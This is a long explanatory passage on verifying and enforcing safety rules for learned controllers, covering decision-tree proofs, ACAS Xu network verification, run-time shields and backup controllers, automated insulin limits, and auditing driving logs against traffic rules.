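For example, a car approaches a stopped bus at 15 metres a second. Once a second, its controller applies a tree with a single test, which brakes the car if the gap is 35 metres or less and otherwise holds its speed. In the model, holding speed closes the gap by 15 metres each second, and braking at 5 m/s² stops the car in 22.5 metres. The car may start anywhere from 45 to 60 metres away.

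When each test in a tree compares one input with one threshold, each leaf covers a box of states, meaning a range of values for each input. The speed here is the same for every car until it brakes, so the box is just a range of gaps, and the proof attempt follows the whole range at once:

1. All the starting gaps are above 35 metres, so every car holds its speed. After one second the gaps run from 30 to 45 metres.
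2. The threshold cuts this range in two. Cars at 30 to 35 metres brake and stop at least 7.5 metres short of the bus.
3. Cars at 35 to 45 metres hold their speed for another second, which leaves them 20 to 30 metres. They then brake, and any car with less than 22.5 metres left hits the bus.

A car that starts at 51 metres, for example, is at 36 metres after one second and 21 after two, which is too close to stop. Only starts between 50 and 52.5 metres end in a crash, so a tester who tried 45, 50, 55 and 60 would have found nothing wrong. Raising the threshold to 38 metres prevents these crashes, because a car just beyond it still has 23 metres left when it brakes a second later.

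Bastani and colleagues used the solver Z3 for this kind of search on their 31-node toy Pong tree. A state consists of five numbers: the ball's horizontal and vertical position, its horizontal and vertical velocity, and the paddle's position. The ball and paddle move in straight lines between bounces, so the formulas contain only linear arithmetic.

The game can go on forever, so the verification relied on a property that repeats. If a ball that starts in the top half of the screen always returns there, the same argument applies from its new position, and the paddle never misses. The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves at least one unit vertically per step, so a trip down and back takes at most 40 steps. Z3 searched for a starting state from which the ball did not return to the top half within 40 steps, and found the losing case near the edge of the screen.

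Either adding a test to the tree or lengthening the paddle from eight units to nine fixed this, and Z3 proved each repair in under five seconds. The longer paddle made the same tree safe by changing only the environment, so an auditor who receives such a proof has to check the length of the real paddle as well as the tree. Bastani and colleagues could not attempt this proof for the Atari version of Pong because they had no model of that game's dynamics.

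### Limits on proofs about trees

In *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (2023), Schilling, Lukina and colleagues studied whether a system controlled by a decision tree always reaches its goal without passing through an unsafe state. They proved that this problem is undecidable when the system can run without a time limit, which means that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every tree and environment.

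The proof shows that a tree can run a computer program. The state consists of two counters and the number of the current instruction. The tree's tests identify that instruction, and the action at the leaf carries it out by changing the state, for instance by adding one to a counter. The system reaches its goal exactly when the program stops. Programs with two counters can compute anything a computer can, and no algorithm can tell for every such program whether it will ever stop. The environment only adds the action to the state, so the general problem is unsolvable even when the environment is this simple.

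With a time limit, the problem is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory limited to a fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. Every known method for such problems can need a running time that grows exponentially.

Neither result prevents a proof for a particular tree. Schilling and colleagues offer a method that often works, based on sets of states like the ranges of gaps above. It repeats these steps:

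1. Pass the current set of states down the tree, and cut it in two wherever a test divides it.
2. For each piece, calculate a region that contains every state the system could pass through until the tree chooses its next action.
3. Check the region against the unsafe states, and continue from the states at the end of the period.

The second step covers the time between decisions. A drone could be inside its safety corridor each time the tree chooses an action and still leave it briefly in between. The solver method would miss this. The regions are usually a little too large, because exact shapes are hard to calculate. The system is safe if an oversized region doesn't overlap the unsafe states, but an overlap may be a real danger or just a result of the extra margin.

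The number of pieces can grow very quickly. One tree, which has 177 nodes, 89 of them leaves, steers a simulated drone for 30 decisions. In the worst case, the method would have to follow about 10^58 pieces. In practice, most sets cross few thresholds, and the proof took at most six and a half minutes. An earlier proof for the drone's source network split the starting area into 16 parts, and each part took 10 to 59 minutes.

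Sometimes the method can prove safety with no time limit. A five-node tree for balancing a pole on a cart pushes left if the pole leans left or is swinging left fast enough, and otherwise pushes right. The analysis eventually stopped finding new combinations of angle and swing, which proves that the pole stays up forever. The proof does not cover the cart's position, so the cart could still run off the end of its track.

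The same task is much harder when the cart must also stay on the track. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) checked six tree policies with almost perfect scores. All six passed for the first ten steps, about a fifth of a second, which is as far as Bastani and colleagues' proof for a cart and pole went. None passed for 200 steps, and the proof for one stopped at 27. *VESPA* also found actual runs that fail for two of the six. One of those two fails from only 12 of 100 million randomly chosen starts, so 1,000 test runs would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including a failure.

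König and colleagues also used the failures to repair trees, tracing each failing box back to earlier states and retraining the tree on runs that began there. On a task in which a weak car has to rock its way up a hill, 53 of 60 attempts produced a proof for every permitted start, compared with 46 when they retrained on ordinary starts. On the cart task, the average proof length rose from 64 steps to at least 93, but the average score fell from 496 to 423 out of 500. Most of those attempts ended because the checker ran out of memory.

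### Checking the network directly

If the tree is only a surrogate, a proof about it applies to the network only as far as the two match, so engineers may prefer to verify the network directly. The best-known early attempt to do this also involved ACAS Xu. Its tables needed more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about whether certified aircraft hardware could store them, so researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate the tables in less than three megabytes.

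*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of these networks. Each network contains 300 units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit therefore has two cases, and the arithmetic is linear within each case. Checking every combination of cases would take 2^300 calculations. Reluplex instead searches for an input that breaks the property without first fixing each unit's case, and it splits a unit into its two cases only if the search has to correct that unit's values repeatedly. Often, only about 10% of the units had to be split.

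Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. For example, they proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in a range of situations where another aircraft is directly ahead. Proving a property about distant, slower aircraft took about 110 hours in total for 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on the other four. They also found an input on which a network disagreed with its lookup table, and planned to retrain the network.

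One property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advisory when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the behaviour turned out to be acceptable and the requirement badly chosen. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may rate another turn above "clear of conflict".

The properties also left much unchecked. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks, one for each table, with every entry in the matching table. The networks agreed with the table in 92% to 99% of situations where it has "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of those where it has a turn. Not all of these disagreements are dangerous, because a weak turn in place of a strong one counts as a disagreement, but proving a handful of properties is a poor substitute for comparing a network with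 the whole table.

When Boniol and colleagues checked the ten properties on the tables themselves, four failed in at least one table. One of the four requires a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Katz and colleagues had proved this property for a single network, which handles only one previous advisory. It holds in three of the tables and fails in two, so their proof does not cover at least one of the failures. Two of the other failed properties concern an advisory's score, which the diagrams do not store, so the two checks can't have been identical.

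These failures don't show whether the tables or the properties are wrong. Boniol and colleagues raise the question but don't answer it, and a solver can't answer it either. Someone who understands collision avoidance has to examine each failing case and decide.

Checking a network used to take far longer than checking a tree. In 2018, Bastani and colleagues measured how far the inputs could change before a Pong controller chose a different action. For a 769-node tree, each check took less than three seconds. For a network, the Reluplex verifier took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the five starting points and did not finish within an hour on the fifth.

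Newer tools have narrowed the gap. Many of them calculate limits on the network's outputs for a whole box of inputs, and split the box if the limits are too loose. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, by Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), finds that many tools now perform about equally well on an ACAS Xu benchmark and differ mainly on other tasks.

### Querying a sepsis policy

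The ACAS Xu properties concern one decision at a time, so proving them does not guarantee that a drone following the advice will avoid a collision. To verify a sequence of decisions, engineers again need a model of the environment. If the model has few enough states, they can run the network in every one.

*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) formally verifies a policy that chooses treatment for sepsis. It uses a model with 717 states, built from about 17,000 intensive-care records by grouping similar patient conditions. Each clinical state has 47 measurements, such as age and blood pressure. The 25 actions combine five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. For each state and action, the model gives the probability of each possible next state, estimated from the records.

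The tool, COOL-MC, starts at the beginning of treatment, runs the network to get its action, adds every state that could follow, and repeats this until it finds no new ones. With the actions fixed, the model shrinks from 112,821 possible transitions to 35,045. A program called Storm then calculates the probability of any event that an auditor can write in a temporal logic with probabilities. This query, in simplified notation, gives the share of patients who survive without ever receiving fluids or vasopressors:

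```
P=? ( no_treatment  U  survived )
```

U means "until", as in the traffic rules. Some of the results are:

| Query | Probability |
|---|---|
| Survival under the best possible policy | 87.5% |
| Survival under the worst possible policy | 63.3% |
| Survival under the trained policy | 87.5% |
| The trained policy gives no treatment and the patient survives | 21.6% |
| The trained policy at some point gives maximum fluids without vasopressors | 54.1% |
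| The trained policy at some point gives the maximum of both | 10.3% |
| Severe organ dysfunction, under the policy that makes it least likely | 44.3% |

The first two rows help in judging any policy on this model because they show how much difference treatment can make. The trained policy matches the best possible one, as expected, because Gross first trained the network to copy an optimal policy that Storm had calculated, then let it practise with a shield that replaced any non-optimal action.

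COOL-MC checks the policy directly, without a surrogate tree. It does not analyse the network's weights, so a far larger network would not make the logic any harder. The queries show what the policy does but not which measurements it responds to, so Gross tested that separately by removing or shuffling one measurement at a time. The amount of fluid given in the previous four hours mattered most in 93.4% of states, so the policy may be continuing or adjusting the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition.

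This doesn't reduce survival in the model, because survival there is already as high as it can be. It could matter for real patients if past doses and present condition are related differently in another hospital. The model can't show whether they are. Its records date from 2001 to 2012, and grouping patients into a few hundred states loses clinical detail. Gross warns that the results should not guide medical practice. The calculation is exact for the model, unlike the estimates for the sepsis trees that rested on a few dozen matching patients. But the model's probabilities are also estimates from past records.

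### Assumptions and scale

Every proof about a controller in its environment depends on the model's assumptions, as the RSS distance does. If the car with the 38-metre threshold can brake at only 4 m/s² on a wet road, it needs 28 metres to stop and may have only 23. The proof also covers only the stated starting conditions, so it does not apply to a car that arrives at 20 metres a second.

Safety depends just as much on the inputs. The 38-metre rule has half a metre to spare, so a sensor that overstates the gap by one metre can cause a crash. Engineers can account for such an error in the proof by widening each range, and a threshold of 39 metres would then be safe. This works only for errors with a known limit, so it does not help when learned perception fails to detect the bus.

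The proof software can introduce errors. Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their checks on the rounding do not fully guarantee the results. VESPA's checker covers a fixed number of steps and assumes that the environment's behaviour is known.

Marzari and colleagues describe checks on single decisions as the most mature part of the field, although even these are NP-hard, so their running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Proofs over many steps have no standard benchmarks yet, and the number of possible states grows so quickly that exact guarantees are limited to small problems. Approximate methods are faster but miss some failures. For a vertical collision avoidance network, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map all the inputs that lead to an unsafe output, while an approximate one took 0.3 seconds and found about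 90% of them.

Policies with memory are even harder to verify, because their actions depend on the whole history so far. COOL-MC does not handle them directly. An engineer can add the relevant history to the state, but each addition multiplies the number of states. The school bus rule, for example, needs the state to record that "this car has stopped for this bus". Marzari and colleagues also list transformers, the type of network behind large language models, and teams of agents as open problems.

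*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, by Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), attributes the difficulty to the growth in complexity that made learned robots capable. When a proof is infeasible, engineers can still use falsification, an automatic search for an input that makes the system violate its specification. Any failure it finds is real, at least in the simulator, but an unsuccessful search does not prove that the system is safe.

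## Enforcing written rules while a learned system runs

A proof in advance that a network is safe has to cover every action it could choose, while a check at run time only has to deal with the action the network has just proposed. A small component between the network and the machine lets each action through, replaces it or takes over control. The proof then has to cover this component and any backup it uses, however large the network is.

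A rule used this way only limits what the system can do. A rule that stops a car from hitting stationary buses, for example, does not determine how fast the car approaches them, which lane it picks or how smoothly it brakes.

### One decision cycle

Take the earlier car that approaches a bus at 15 metres a second, decides once a second and needs 22.5 metres to stop. Suppose a network now drives it and a shield checks each action:

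1. **Observe.** The sensors report a speed of 15 m/s and a gap of 36 metres.
2. **Compute the safe actions.** Holding speed for another second would leave 21 metres, which is too short to stop in. Braking now would leave 13.5 metres to spare, so braking is the only safe action.
3. **Compare.** The network has proposed holding speed, which is not a safe action.
4. **Substitute.** The shield tells the car to brake.
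5. **Log.** The software records the gap, the speed, the proposed action, the action it carried out and the rule that caused the change.

At 60 metres both actions are safe, so the shield does not intervene. The rule amounts to "never hold speed with less than 37.5 metres left".

The log needs both actions. If it contained only the braking, nobody could tell whether the network or the shield had stopped the car.

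*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two places for a shield. It can come after the network and check the chosen action, as here, or come before the network and give it a list of safe actions to choose from. With a list, the network never chooses a forbidden action, so engineers who want to know what it would have done without the shield must record that separately.

### Shields computed from a model

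Working out the safe actions is easy for one car and one bus. For larger problems, software calculates them from a model of the environment. Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2025), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of taking action a in state s, with h steps to go, as

risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · risk(s′, h − 1)

The sum runs over every possible next state s′, and P is the probability of s′. The last term is the lowest risk that any policy could achieve from s′. The formula gives the risk of taking action a once and then always choosing the safest available action. The shield allows action a if this risk is no higher than a chosen limit.

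With a limit of zero, a system that starts in a safe state never reaches a bad one, at least in the model. With any higher limit, this kind of shield no longer guarantees that the overall risk stays within the limit. Suppose the limit is 1%, and a shortcut has a 1% chance of a crash but otherwise leads back to a perfectly safe state. The shield allows the shortcut every time, and the chance of a crash within 100 shortcuts is about 63%.

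Heck, Macák and colleagues prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) that no shield can always keep overall risk within a limit without interfering with some policies that already meet it. Suppose a robot arrives at one of two doors with equal probability, each door offers a safe action and a disastrous one, and the overall risk must not exceed 50%. A policy that chooses disaster at only one door is within the limit. When the robot reaches a door, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done at the other. Allowing the disastrous action at both doors would let a policy reach a risk of 100%, but blocking it at either door would interfere with a policy that met the limit. An auditor should therefore ask whether a stated risk limit applies to each action or to the whole journey.

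The model matters as much as the limit. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that generates the model automatically from a simulated grid world, so the user doesn't have to write or inspect it. This is convenient for research, but an auditor would still have to inspect the model.

### Splitting a shield into smaller trees

Software usually stores a shield as a table that lists the allowed actions for each state. A decision tree is easier to read, but a shield tends to need a larger tree than a policy does. A policy picks one action per state, so a single leaf can cover all the states where braking is a good choice. A shield has to list every allowed action, so its tree must separate two states even if their sets of allowed actions differ by only one action. Five actions can form 31 non-empty sets.

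Rieder and colleagues split the explanation into three levels. The first is a tree that sorts states into four categories: safe, where the shield allows every action; critical, where it allows only some; dangerous, where every action exceeds the risk limit; and unsafe, where the system has already broken the rule. The second is a tree that covers one critical or dangerous leaf of the first and gives the actions allowed there. In a dangerous state, the shield allows only the least risky action. The third level shows what could happen after a blocked action, even if the system took the safest actions from then on.

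In one example, a car is four metres from an object. The first tree classifies the state as critical because the distance is between three and ten metres. The second allows only braking because the distance is under five metres. The third shows that holding speed would bring the car within two metres, where even braking would end in a collision.

They measured the sizes on simulated motorways and on an aircraft that has to follow the centre line of a taxiway:

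| Scenario | Table entries | Nodes in a single tree | Nodes in the first-level tree | Average nodes in a second-level tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiway | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Slippery taxiway | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

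The paper's appendix gives slightly different sizes for the largest case, just under 70 nodes for the first level and 36 for the second.

The hierarchy helps most when a reader has a question about a single decision. In the largest case, the reader needs about 100 nodes instead of 555. An auditor checking the entire shield has to read every second-level tree. The 57-node first-level tree has 29 leaves, and if 12 or more of them need a second-level tree of average size, the hierarchy has more nodes in total than the single tree.

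The size of a tree also depends on its predicates. Much of the largest first-level tree deals with special cases in which the car can escape by changing lane and braking. Rieder and colleagues say that one extra predicate for these cases would shrink the tree drastically, but someone who understands the problem has to think of it. The researchers have not yet tested whether people understand the trees.

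### Switching to a backup controller

A shield of this kind needs a model of what every action might lead to. A simpler design, the Simplex architecture, only checks whether one fallback plan would still work. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller without a safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems.

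*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes Auto GCAS, a system on the F-16 fighter that keeps pilots from flying into the ground. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a tight turn, and his jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up. It was monitoring a human pilot, but it would work the same way with a neural network because it doesn't depend on the controller's internal workings.

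Auto GCAS predicts the path of its recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a map of the terrain. When the predicted path, plus a safety buffer, meets the ground, the system starts the manoeuvre, because recovery may be impossible once the aircraft is in an unsafe position. For a car, a backup that brakes at rate b can stop within a gap of d from speeds up to √(2bd).

The designer also has to decide when the monitor should hand control back. If it does so as soon as the danger has passed, the system can switch rapidly between the two controllers and wear out its machinery. Auto GCAS keeps control until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes how methods for calculating where the backup can still recover tend to be more cautious when they need less computing while the system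 runs, so the monitor switches earlier than necessary.

### Four assumptions

Both designs can guarantee that a system stays within its limit whatever the network proposes, but only under four assumptions:

| Assumption | Shield computed from a model | Backup controller |
|---|---|---|
| Correct inputs | The shield must know which state the system is in | The monitor must know how close the danger is |
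| A sound model | It must cover the results of every action | It must predict the results of the backup plan |
| Enough time | The check must finish before the action is due | The switch must happen while the backup can still succeed |
| A safe action exists | The system must start in a state with one | The backup must work from the state in which it takes over |

The second assumption did not fully hold for Rieder and colleagues. Their motorway shield allowed no risk, but a few crashes still occurred during training on the hardest motorway because the model did not exactly match the simulator.

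Engineers can relax the first assumption by letting perception report a set of possible states instead of a single state. A shield could then allow only the actions that are safe in every state in the set. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) presents a shield that works with such sets, but the shield's size grows exponentially with the number of states perception can report. Ten states, for example, form 1,023 non-empty sets.

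Another approach is to give the safety component its own simple sensor software. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) uses a detector based on lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The detector is certain to find an obstacle of height y at distance x if y ≥ kx + b, where k and b depend on the equipment. For illustration, if k were 0.01 and b were 0.2 metres, it would find anything at least 0.6 metres high within 40 metres. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² would then have to stay below 20 m/s to stop within that distance, even before allowing for reaction time. An auditor can check this speed limit. But the guarantee assumes that no sensor fails and that obstacles are stationary or moving away, so it does not cover a child who runs into the road.

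### Filtering a language model's driving

*SanDRA* applies this kind of check to a language model's driving decisions. Software describes the traffic in English, and the model ranks three pairs of actions, such as "decelerate" and "follow the lane". The software turns each pair into temporal logic and can add German traffic rules on safe distance, needless hard braking and speed limits.

The software then calculates the reachable set for each moment in the next few seconds, meaning all the positions and speeds the car could have by then without colliding or breaking a rule. If the set becomes empty, the car cannot safely carry out that pair, and the software tries the next one. If no pair passes, the car follows a fail-safe plan, such as braking to a stop.

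The calculated sets are slightly too large, like the regions in Schilling and colleagues' proofs. An empty set therefore proves that an action is impossible, but a non-empty set does not prove that the car can carry it out. The long-term guarantee comes from the fail-safe plan, which the software prepares in parallel.

*SanDRA* reports these results for GPT-4o on a simulated four-lane motorway with dense traffic, alongside DiLu, the language-model driver that ADRD also competed against:

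| Driver | Runs without a collision | Time spent on the fail-safe plan | Distance in completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53% | – | 95 m |
| *SanDRA*, likely movements of other cars | 73% | 7% | 94 m |
| The same, with traffic rules | 97% | 25% | 68 m |
| *SanDRA*, all possible movements | 100% | 7% | 89 m |
| The same, with traffic rules | 100% | 27% | 70 m |

Predicting only the most likely movements was not enough, because other cars sometimes did something else. The two versions that allowed for all possible movements each had no collisions in 90 runs across this setting and two others. Those runs used only 30 different starting situations, so the test alone could not rule out a collision rate of nearly 10%. The proof is stronger evidence, provided the other cars move only in ways it allows for.

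With the traffic rules added, the car spent about a quarter of its time on the fail-safe plan and covered less distance, mainly because most runs began with it too close to the vehicle ahead. Even then, it obeyed all three rules and avoided a collision in only about 70% of the time steps.

The check took 0.033 seconds on average, while GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds to answer and a smaller model on a local computer took 0.67 seconds. At 7.7 m/s, the speed in one of the paper's examples, a car travels 43 metres while GPT-4o answers. Checking all 12 possible pairs without a language model was also faster than waiting for one. The software can find the safe actions without the language model, but the model is useful for ranking them by preference.

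### Limits on automated insulin

Automated insulin systems use both kinds of protection. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and a controller adjusts the pump. Most commercial controllers use conventional formulas, but the same limits could also constrain a learned one.

Dose limits cap how much insulin the controller can give. Tandem's Control-IQ system can add a correction dose when it predicts glucose above 180 mg/dL, but at most once an hour. It calculates the dose needed to reach 110 mg/dL and delivers 60% of it, up to six units. If one unit lowers a person's glucose by 50 mg/dL, a predicted level of 240 calls for 2.6 units and the pump gives about 1.6, assuming no earlier insulin is still active. If the sensor reads much too high, these limits reduce the harm but don't eliminate it.

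In *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia*, Bergenstal and colleagues (2013) tested low-glucose suspension, which stops an insulin pump for up to two hours when glucose falls to a set threshold. In a three-month randomised trial of 247 people with type 1 diabetes, those with the feature had 1.5 night-time lows a week, compared with 2.2 for those without it.

The rule prevented only about a third of the lows because a pump can't take back insulin it has already delivered, and that insulin keeps working for hours. By the time glucose reaches the threshold, it may be too late to prevent a low. Newer pumps therefore stop delivering insulin sooner. The PROLOG trial (Forlenza et al., 2018) tested one that stops if glucose is below 70 or if it predicts a level below 80 within 30 minutes. The 103 participants spent a median of 2.6% of their time below 70 with the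 feature and 3.2% without it, or about 37 minutes a day instead of 46.

Stopping the pump is safe only for a while, because a person with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin for many hours can develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. The rule that stops the pump therefore needs a second rule that restarts it. The pump can also stop unnecessarily, because sleeping on the sensor can cause a false low reading.

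### Needless interventions and conflicting rules

Operators may switch off a safety component that intervenes too often. The requirements for Auto GCAS, a collision-avoidance system, were, in order of priority, to do no harm, not to interfere and to prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues say that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn it off.

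The designers of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) needed to define a needless intervention. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the designers counted an automatic recovery as justified if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. Pilots can also choose a mode with smaller buffers or switch the system off, and it does not act during landings or aerial refuelling. An auditor has to read these exceptions along with the rule.

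Bansal and colleagues measured the drawback of a safety layer in a simulated car. They made a driving network miss a parked obstacle by replaying the actions it had taken on an empty road. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the network crashed in all ten runs without the safety layer and in none with it. When the obstacle was in the next lane and posed no danger, the network alone completed all ten runs. With the safety layer, it completed only one, because the layer braked to a full stop.

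Giving the safety layer the network's own lane detection raised this to seven out of ten. The layer then only released the throttle for obstacles in the next lane. But if the network misses an obstacle and places it in the wrong lane, the car may only slow down where the original design would have stopped. Bansal and colleagues point out that neither design's guarantee covers faulty lane detection. The risk is still higher when lane detection fails, so a safety case should mention it.

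The safety layer can also send the planner information about the obstacle and request a new plan before overriding it. In a separate test with a planner that could use this information, the car completed 29 of 39 runs past an obstacle in its own lane.

Conflicts between rules also cause interventions. In one of *SanDRA*'s examples, a car on a city street is too close to the vehicle ahead. It can restore the safe distance only by braking hard, which the rule against needless hard braking forbids. No action satisfies both rules, so the fail-safe plan takes over. The braking rule makes an exception for fail-safe actions, which in effect gives safe distance priority. Anyone who reads the two rules without the exception would miss this ranking.

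### When the policy depends on the shield

A network that trains with a shield may never learn to avoid the danger itself. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 policies and tested them with and without a safety filter. In one task, a spacecraft has to dock with another without approaching too fast. These are the success rates for one training method and one type of filter:

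| Task and training | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Docking in two dimensions | 92% | 34% |
| The same, with a penalty for each intervention | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | 50% | 44% |
| The same, with a penalty for each intervention | 89% | 92% |

Policies came to depend on the filter partly by chance, since those that differed only in their random starting point turned out differently. Penalising each intervention by the filter made dependence less likely but did not always prevent it. The most reliable method was to train without the filter and penalise unsafe behaviour, which is practical only where failures during training do no harm.

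*FAITH* (2026) reports that a policy performed worse at its task when its training left out the filter's effect on its actions, because it had not adapted to being overruled. Developers may therefore have to choose between a policy that works well with the filter and one that is safe without it.

A policy can fail at its task while its safety figures stay good. In *Guardian* (2025), one shielded policy's task performance collapsed partway through training, but the time before its first safety violation remained high.

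A network's reliance on the shield matters because the shield can fail too. Suppose the shield's sensors miss one stopped bus in 1,000. If the network on its own would fail to stop for one bus in 100, and the two failures are independent, the car passes one bus in 100,000. If the network has come to rely on the shield and would fail to stop half the time, the car passes one in 2,000. An auditor can check for this reliance by counting in the log how often the shield had to replace an action the network proposed.

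## Testing deployed systems against the rules they should follow

An auditor can test a system that has no shield, without seeing any of its software, if there is a record of what the system did. The auditor uses a monitor, a program that checks behaviour against written rules and reports violations without changing the system's actions. A monitor can run live or check a log afterwards.

### From a log to a verdict

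Suppose a car in North Carolina meets a stopped school bus, and its log has an entry every two seconds:

| Time | Lights flashing | Stop arm out | Bus moving | Car's speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | yes | yes | no | 6.0 m/s |
| 2 s | yes | yes | no | 0.0 m/s |
| 4 s | yes | yes | no | 0.0 m/s |
| 6 s | yes | yes | no | 1.5 m/s |
| 8 s | yes | yes | no | 4.0 m/s |
| 10 s | no | no | no | 5.0 m/s |
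| 12 s | no | no | yes | 8.0 m/s |

A car that has stopped for the bus must stay stopped until the arm is in, the lights are off and the bus is moving. The monitor checks this in three steps:

1. It turns the entries into predicates. The car counts as stopped at 0.2 m/s or less, which allows for sensor noise. "This car has stopped for this bus" becomes true at 2 seconds and stays true, and the release condition first holds at 12 seconds.
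2. It evaluates the formula over time. The car has to be stopped at every entry from 2 seconds until the release. It is moving at 6, 8 and 10 seconds, so the formula is false.
3. It reports the violation, the time it began (6 seconds) and the margin. The margin at each entry is 0.2 minus the speed, and the lowest one counts for the whole wait. Here that is 0.2 − 5.0, or −4.8 m/s.

A live monitor could report this violation at 6 seconds, but it could not confirm before the release that a car had kept the rule. If the log stopped at 4 seconds, the right verdict would be "no violation so far".

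The same log has a different margin under the Texas rule. In Texas, the duty to wait ends when the signals stop, at 10 seconds, so the worst entry is at 8 seconds and the margin is −3.8 m/s. A car that waited for the signals to stop but left before the bus moved would pass in Texas and fail in North Carolina.

The margin reflects only the quantity its predicate measures, which here is how fast the car was going when it should have been stopped. An auditor who wants to know how close the car came to a child would have to log the distance to the nearest pedestrian.

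A car that never meets a school bus satisfies the rule for school buses, because a rule of the form "if this, then that" is true whenever the "if" part is false. The monitor should therefore measure violations per encounter with a school bus rather than per mile driven.

The monitor also needs a source for its predicates. If it takes them from the car's own perception and the car misses a bus, the log contains neither an encounter nor a violation. In Austin, the school district had a source separate from the cars. Education Week (2026) reports that cameras on the buses recorded Waymo's cars passing illegally.

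### What a clean record shows

If a car breaks a rule in a share p of its encounters, and the encounters are independent, the chance of seeing no violation in n of them is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so an auditor who sees no violations in n encounters can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 3/n.

For 100 clean encounters, the limit is 3%. A fleet with that record that meets 1,000 stopped buses a day could still pass 30 of them. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean encounters. One violation raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, and two raise it to 6.3.

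Real encounters are seldom independent. A car that meets the same bus at the same stop every morning adds a lot to n without testing much that is new. The encounters also have to involve the same software, but developers of driverless cars update theirs often.

### Judging a robot from outside

*ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) uses monitors as the basis for a full audit procedure. It models a regulator who can't see inside a robot's software and a designer who can. The regulator writes the requirements in signal temporal logic, watches the robot, calculates a margin for each rule on each run, and recommends what to fix. The designer then changes the rewards and retrains the robot, and the regulator tests it again.

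The regulator looks at the average margin over all runs, the worst margin, and the average margin among the runs that broke the rule. If the worst margin is far below the average among violations, failures are rare but severe, and the regulator asks for a study of unusual cases. If violations are frequent or generally severe, the regulator recommends improving the policy.

Sakano and colleagues tried this on a car in the video game *Mario Kart* and on a small wheeled robot that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles:

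| Rule | Runs that passed, before | Runs that passed, after | Average violation, before | Average violation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car: stay below 90 km/h | 30% | 83% | −11.45 | −5.25 |
| Car: return to the track within 60 steps | 8% | 99% | −19 | −19 |
| Car: after a sharp turn begins, wait to accelerate | 87% | 95% | −1.56 | −2.13 |
| Robot: no long, sharp turns | 9% | 36% | −0.01 | −0.01 |
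| Robot: reach the target within 800 steps | 18% | 54% | −0.48 | −0.31 |
| Robot: do not linger within 0.5 m of an obstacle | 45% | 67% | −0.14 | −0.13 |

The pass rate and the margin can move in opposite directions, so an auditor who received only the pass rates would not know whether the remaining violations had become more or less severe. After retraining, the car broke the acceleration rule less often, but its remaining violations were worse on average. On the track rule, the car went from failing nearly every run to failing one in 100, and that one failure was as bad as the earlier ones.

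The margins can't be compared between rules, because one is in kilometres per hour and another in metres. Sakano and colleagues combine them into a single safety score using weights for importance, so each weight also has to convert between units. Whoever sets the weights could easily make a rule count for far more than intended.

The average improvement was 39.5 percentage points. Sakano and colleagues report 43.8, apparently because one table's caption lists the gain on sharp turns as 53 points, while the table itself lists 27. They also report a 27% improvement on the physical robot, but this is the same as the simulated result for sharp turns. Their evidence from the physical robot is a comparison of its paths, which were smoother after retraining.

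It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the regulator's advice. The wheeled robot had only 500 episodes of training before the first test, and Sakano and colleagues describe it as under-trained. It then trained for a few hundred more episodes with the new rewards. A second robot with the extra training and the old rewards would have separated the two effects. The racing car's new reward formula leaves out lap time, which may be part of why the car slowed down.

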